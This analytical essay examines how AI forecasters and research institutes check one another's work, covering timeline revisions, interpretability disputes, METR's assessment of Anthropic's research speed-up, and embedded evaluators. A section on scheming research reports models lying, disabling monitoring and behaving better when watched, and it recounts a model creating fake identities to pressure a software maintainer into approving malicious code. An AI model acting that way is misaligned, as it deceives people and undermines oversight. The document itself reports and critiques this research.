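According to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel pools the judgements of several forecasters and publishes a range with the result. For example, its *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) gives a 43% chance, with a range of 30% to 62%, that shipping in the Strait of Hormuz would recover to half its pre-war level by mid-July. Croxton's article is about AI speeding up AI research, which METR had just measured, so Sentinel probably did not base its revision on wholly separate evidence. It is unclear how much weight its forecasters gave to METR's report.

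In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies, so a large change of mind was understandable. But another forecaster who reads the report and finds it convincing adds little new evidence, much like a second analysis of the same experiment.

Forecasters had relied on METR's measurements well before November. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's data on how long a software task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw serious weaknesses in relying on that data alone, so they added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, but their dates hardly changed. METR's data had also helped to bring the project's forecasts forward in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where one author's date for AI that could replace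 a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also used METR's tasks to judge the pace of progress. LEAP asks its panellists to predict METR's results, and both sceptics and concerned participants chose a METR finding as one of their best cruxes.

Forecasters also sometimes use one another as reference points. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first described their own dates by naming the AI Futures author they were closest to, then gave a different answer after working through the numbers more carefully.

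So the November revisions deserve more weight than one forecast, but far less than one forecast for each person who announced them. Lifland and colleagues also considered other evidence, and AI's results in mathematics didn't depend on METR. The next most useful evidence would be measurements from inside another company, ideally made by a different evaluator.

### Disagreement between communities and agreement within them

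People who work on AI risk give higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and earlier dates for AGI, than almost anyone else. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036.

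LEAP's experts gave 2050 a few months later. Each definition was stricter in one respect, since the summit's included physical jobs and LEAP's required AI to beat strong professionals in every desk job. Academics' dates can also change greatly with the definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Even so, the middle half of the summit's answers spanned only five years, a strikingly narrow range for a question on which other experts differ by decades.

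That agreement is weak evidence that 2033 is right. People who expect AGI late in the century have less reason to make a career of its dangers, so they are less likely to attend. One critic also complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain views, recommended that they read memos by leading members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address how the invitees were selected.

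Superforecasters are also a community, with a shared habit of expecting little change. They earned their reputation on short-run questions, mostly in politics, where that expectation is usually right. The same habit led most of them to underestimate AI in the tournament. Members of each community can catch one another's mistakes, but they have trouble noticing an assumption they all started with.

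The gap between communities' forecasts is more informative. If one group says 20% and another says 0.12% about the same event, at least one of them is badly wrong, and they can't be making all the same errors. A sceptical group is therefore more useful for getting independent estimates than another institute that recruits from the people invited to the summit. Staff who take the sceptics' forecasts seriously would also have to explain why they disagree, which they can avoid if they only discuss their forecasts with like-minded colleagues.

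Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, another common method, gives 1.7%. The forecasts themselves give no reason to prefer either method. Anyone who wants a single figure first has to decide how far to trust a long theoretical argument about machines that don't exist yet, which is one of the questions the sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed on after eight weeks.

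## Repeated work and mutual checks among the institutes

Many forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 were reacting to a single measurement by one institute. How much weight that measurement deserves depends partly on whether anyone else has repeated or tested it.

Some disputes between groups have left a public record of a claim, an objection, a reply and sometimes a change of mind. These cases are the easiest to study, but we can't tell from them how often institutes check each other, because there is no record of the checks that nobody made. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is a good place to look for repeated work, since several groups have worked on the same few problems.

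### Two papers in three weeks

A language model contains many simple units called neurons. Each one produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text the model processes. Researchers hoped to understand a model by finding out what made each neuron respond, but some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in a model that classifies images responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

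A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to unpack them. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total of the f's, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then try to interpret the features instead of the neurons.

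Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in mid-September 2023. About three weeks later, a team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same basic method. Cunningham's team worked on small public models, while Anthropic's team worked on a very small model of its own and split its 512 neurons into thousands of features. Both teams found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

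Neither team reran the other's procedure on the other's model, so this wasn't replication. But it was more useful than plain duplication, because readers learned that the method did not depend on a quirk of one model.

The agreement between the two papers couldn't reveal problems they shared. Later tests showed that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also get good summary scores, so the usual scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has picked up anything the model learned. Both teams also started from the belief that single neurons were the wrong thing to study, so the second team had no more reason to question it than the first.

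### Old methods under new names

Transformer reports a complaint from some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text. They say newcomers to interpretability don't engage properly with academic conferences and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

Sparse autoencoders give the complaint some basis. Anant Subramanian and colleagues had already used one in 2018 to make word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words, easier to interpret. The 2023 papers went beyond this by studying the internal activity of language models and testing how features affected a model's output. Unknowingly repeating an older method is the clearest form of duplicated effort, and newcomers who do it may make mistakes that others have already learned to avoid.

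Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected to the popularity of this kind of interpretability for another reason. He called it "misguided" and attributed its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. If he is right, several groups chose the same topic because they had taken the same advice, and the number of groups is little evidence of how promising the topic is. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own work in this area.

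### Reading single neurons after all

In 2026 several groups questioned the belief that had led researchers to sparse autoencoders in the first place.

| Date | Work | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| January | Arora and colleagues | Neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do |
| October | Cammarata, at Goodfire | Most neurons have one main job |
| 10 November | Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire | Neurons are sparse, and short descriptions can predict how they behave |
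| 23 November | Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellows programme | A neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once |
| 28 November | inneratom-ai | Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total |

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used their result to trace how models reach an answer, which they did without training a second network. The most widely read argument came nine months later in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the standard evidence for superposition. Much of it came from an old image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata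 blames the model's design and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a technical companion to the essay. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One of their examples is a neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

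Most researchers had judged neurons by the inputs that made them fire. Goodfire and Anthropic, separate companies with different staff and different measurements, both found that this made neurons look less coherent than they were. This was probably, in part, a common error that the two groups corrected in different ways.

But the two sides are more closely connected than the company names suggest. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and its lead author, Chris Olah, went on to co-found Anthropic and lead its interpretability research. Cammarata says that the old evidence had convinced him too. So people from the original school changed its view, which counts against Crane's worry that a school's members accept their leader's ideas uncritically. Shone and Dunlap also published weeks after Cammarata's essay had circulated widely. They had probably started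 before it came out, but the dates alone can't show that they reached their view independently.

Researchers also still disagree about how large the error was. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that all of the Goodfire paper's sparsity figures came from one model. In that model, Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the parts they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, though the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even the 21.5% share was much higher than Goodfire's 7.8%.

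This is the closest thing to replication in the episode, because it applied one group's criterion to new models and reported where the result changed. It appeared 18 days after the paper it tested. The test addresses only part of Cammarata's claim, because people may not be able to understand the active neurons even when only a small share are active.

Anthropic's fellows also tested whether neurons were useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. If these results hold, several institutes have done some unnecessary work on autoencoders since 2023, and for the same reason.

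### Scheming models and signing apes

In AI safety, scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Since 2024 several institutes have reported that models lied, disabled monitoring or behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

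A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have noticed some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first thought Nim was making sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he saw that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Terrace published this finding in 1979, and support for research on teaching sign language to apes soon faded.

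Summerfield and colleagues saw three of the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers attributed human motives to models too readily, relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many studies also had no proper comparison. Suppose a model told to achieve a goal at any cost disables its monitor in 12% of trials. Before researchers blame a hidden goal, they need to know how often the model does this without that instruction, or when its goal doesn't conflict with its developers' wishes. If the rate is still 11%, clumsiness is a better explanation.

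Summerfield and colleagues also raised the question of independence. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they wrote that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Danchev and colleagues found that this kind of overlap was associated with less reliable claims in biology. However, Summerfield and colleagues accepted that most of the researchers studying scheming were motivated by real concern, and they wanted that research to continue and improve.

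The later work answers some of the objections about method. Apollo Research, which had produced some of the best-known results, later studied scheming with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists experiments on how a model's awareness of being watched affects its behaviour, and on whether training makes models favour the preferences of whatever grades them over the wishes of users or of OpenAI's leaders. In the second experiment, researchers taught models that the grader wanted one thing and other people wanted another, then observed which they followed, so the comparison was built in. The critique may not have caused this change, because some of the joint work appeared only two months after it, and the researchers must have planned that work before the critique.

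The evidence is also no longer limited to contrived tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to a report on the incident, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. This happened during a test by the AI Security Institute, where most of the critics worked. The incident shows that a model can deceive a real person, but it doesn't settle the critics' question of whether the model had a lasting goal of its own or was carrying out a task recklessly.

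Summerfield and colleagues checked reasoning and didn't rerun any experiments, so their work resembles Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof more than Clauser's repetition of the Harvard experiment. Unlike Hermann, they had readers, partly because they worked at a well-known institute.

### A timelines model taken apart

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI would become better than the best human programmers. One version started from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI could complete and estimated how many more times that length would have to double. In a large share of its simulations, the model assumed that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

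In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the equations and the code. titotal's main objection was that this assumption decided much of the answer. If the first doubling takes T months, an unlimited number of doublings takes

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

If T is five months, AI can therefore complete tasks of any length after 50 months, whatever task length it starts from. The table shows that the difficulty of the target then matters little.

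| Doublings needed | Each takes five months | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

Ten extra doublings make the required task about a thousand times longer. On the steady trend this adds more than four years, but on the accelerating trend the second set of ten adds only 11 months and the third only four months. titotal thought the authors had given far too little evidence for an assumption with this much influence. titotal also reported that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the curve in their model, and that part of the code ignored a calculation that the written description included in the method.

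Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, replied publicly within days. He acknowledged several of the errors, and the team revised its description and code. He still thought that doublings would probably speed up. One argument for this is that moving from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. He and titotal also disagreed about whether a rough model is better than none. titotal thought that equations and simulations had made a guess look more scientific than it was.

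The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model's dates for the full automation of programming were several years later, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This is a clear case of correction, since an outsider found errors, the group admitted them, and its published work changed.

As titotal showed, the model gave readers less reason to believe the forecast than it appeared to, but the original dates could still be roughly right. The project moved its dates forward again in 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that research at Anthropic had sped up several months ahead of the scenario.

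The person who found the problem wrote as an individual, as happened with the misdescribed result from the LEAP survey. The code was public, so someone without an institute's resources could check it. Measurements made inside an AI company are much harder to check.

### How much faster Anthropic's research is going

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR (2025) obtained extra evidence that was not public, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review.

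In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. A reader who compared only the two organisations' conclusions would have missed the weaknesses in the report's evidence.

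The most important exchange followed the August 2026 report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with the private version that METR read. Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

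The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if two conditions hold:

- the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
- AI's help with research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

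METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the August report had understated the speed-up. Telling readers that a highly uncertain estimate of 1.97 is below two gives them very little information and may reassure them without good reason.

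For its own estimate, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They studied test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR's main estimate was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, measured on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only the uncertainty about each model's score, so the true uncertainty is larger. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the method may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

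METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

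Anthropic's position changed afterwards, though METR may not have been the cause. Days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted the practical conclusion without accepting that its August statement had been wrong.

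METR corrected the interpretation of Anthropic's data but did not replicate the data, since it neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. If the company's records were misleading, METR would probably have been misled too. In METR's favour, the result went against its staff's expectations. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a large speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

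Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, appears to offer a further check. If Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, its methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and their experiments matter equally for finding such improvements, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by about four to nine. She raises her rough estimate to ten because ideas also get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

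The two numbers are surprisingly close, but neither is an independent test of METR's result. Cotra's calculation starts from that result, and staff answered the polls with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) gives its main reasons. The company's internal capabilities index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of the production code. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

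The two results are compatible because they concern different companies and rely on different indices. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers shows how much the choice of models can matter. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, whereas Google DeepMind named computing power as a main cause of its best result.

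The results also differ in who checked them. METR, whose staff had no stake in Anthropic's sales, assessed Anthropic, while Google DeepMind assessed itself. Google DeepMind's account soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains. He may have meant something compatible with the October report, such as useful help that had not yet changed the overall rate, but confirming this would require access to the company's data.

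Two companies duplicated effort by asking nearly the same question within weeks of each other, but readers can't compare their answers. The answers would be comparable if one assessor applied the same method to both companies. A second assessor could then repeat the analysis for at least one of them to show whether the method was at fault.

### Working inside the companies

Outside groups can often test a released model without permission, but only the developer can show them its training records and unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding of them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar "employee-like access" in September 2026.

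The terms vary considerably.

| Assessor | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could refuse requests and redact anything not already public |
| METR at Anthropic, arrangement announced in October | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
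| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Approves the staff, can ask for redactions, and bars published results on models used only inside the company |

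Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees are the ones who tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

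*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction, on Apollo Research, which can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence Von Arx considers most useful.

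The timing of publication also matters. OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosure periods. A delay gives the company time to fix a dangerous weakness before others learn of it. But even without a formal delay, about three months passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's public correction. A company whose progress has doubled in speed would advance as far in that time as it used to in six months.

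These terms can limit the independence of even an honest assessor. A company that can refuse access next year has some influence over an assessor that wants to return, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free computing credit from it. METR has also received access and credit from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

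Some of OpenAI's assessors have closer ties to the company. Apollo has already published research with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether such problems remain. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. These ties bring useful knowledge, but they make each group less independent and give it more reason to soften its criticism.

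There are few assessors, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other groups cannot repeat a test if only one group can see the evidence.

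VentureBeat reported that two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 scored as better aligned than one of Anthropic's own leading models. That result is more believable than the reverse would have been, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it. Anthropic said that no single team could explore all the useful ways to design such tests.

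### Missing reviews and dropped checks

Readers can't account for a vetoed review as they can for a redacted one, because they never see it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But suppose companies had 100 such reviews done, 20 were critical, and the companies vetoed half of the critical ones. Readers would see 90 reviews, only 11% of them critical, even if every published review was completely honest.

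Selection can also happen earlier, in ways that a count of rejected papers would not show. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's staff needed much less evidence to publish claims about how good AI would be than to discuss its downsides. Another former employee said the review process affected which projects people were willing to start.

Even when a check finds a problem, outsiders may not learn whether the company has solved it. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If Transluce finds a serious flaw only in a model OpenAI uses internally, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but can't publish the result.

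During METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders know about the dropped check only because METR was free to report it.
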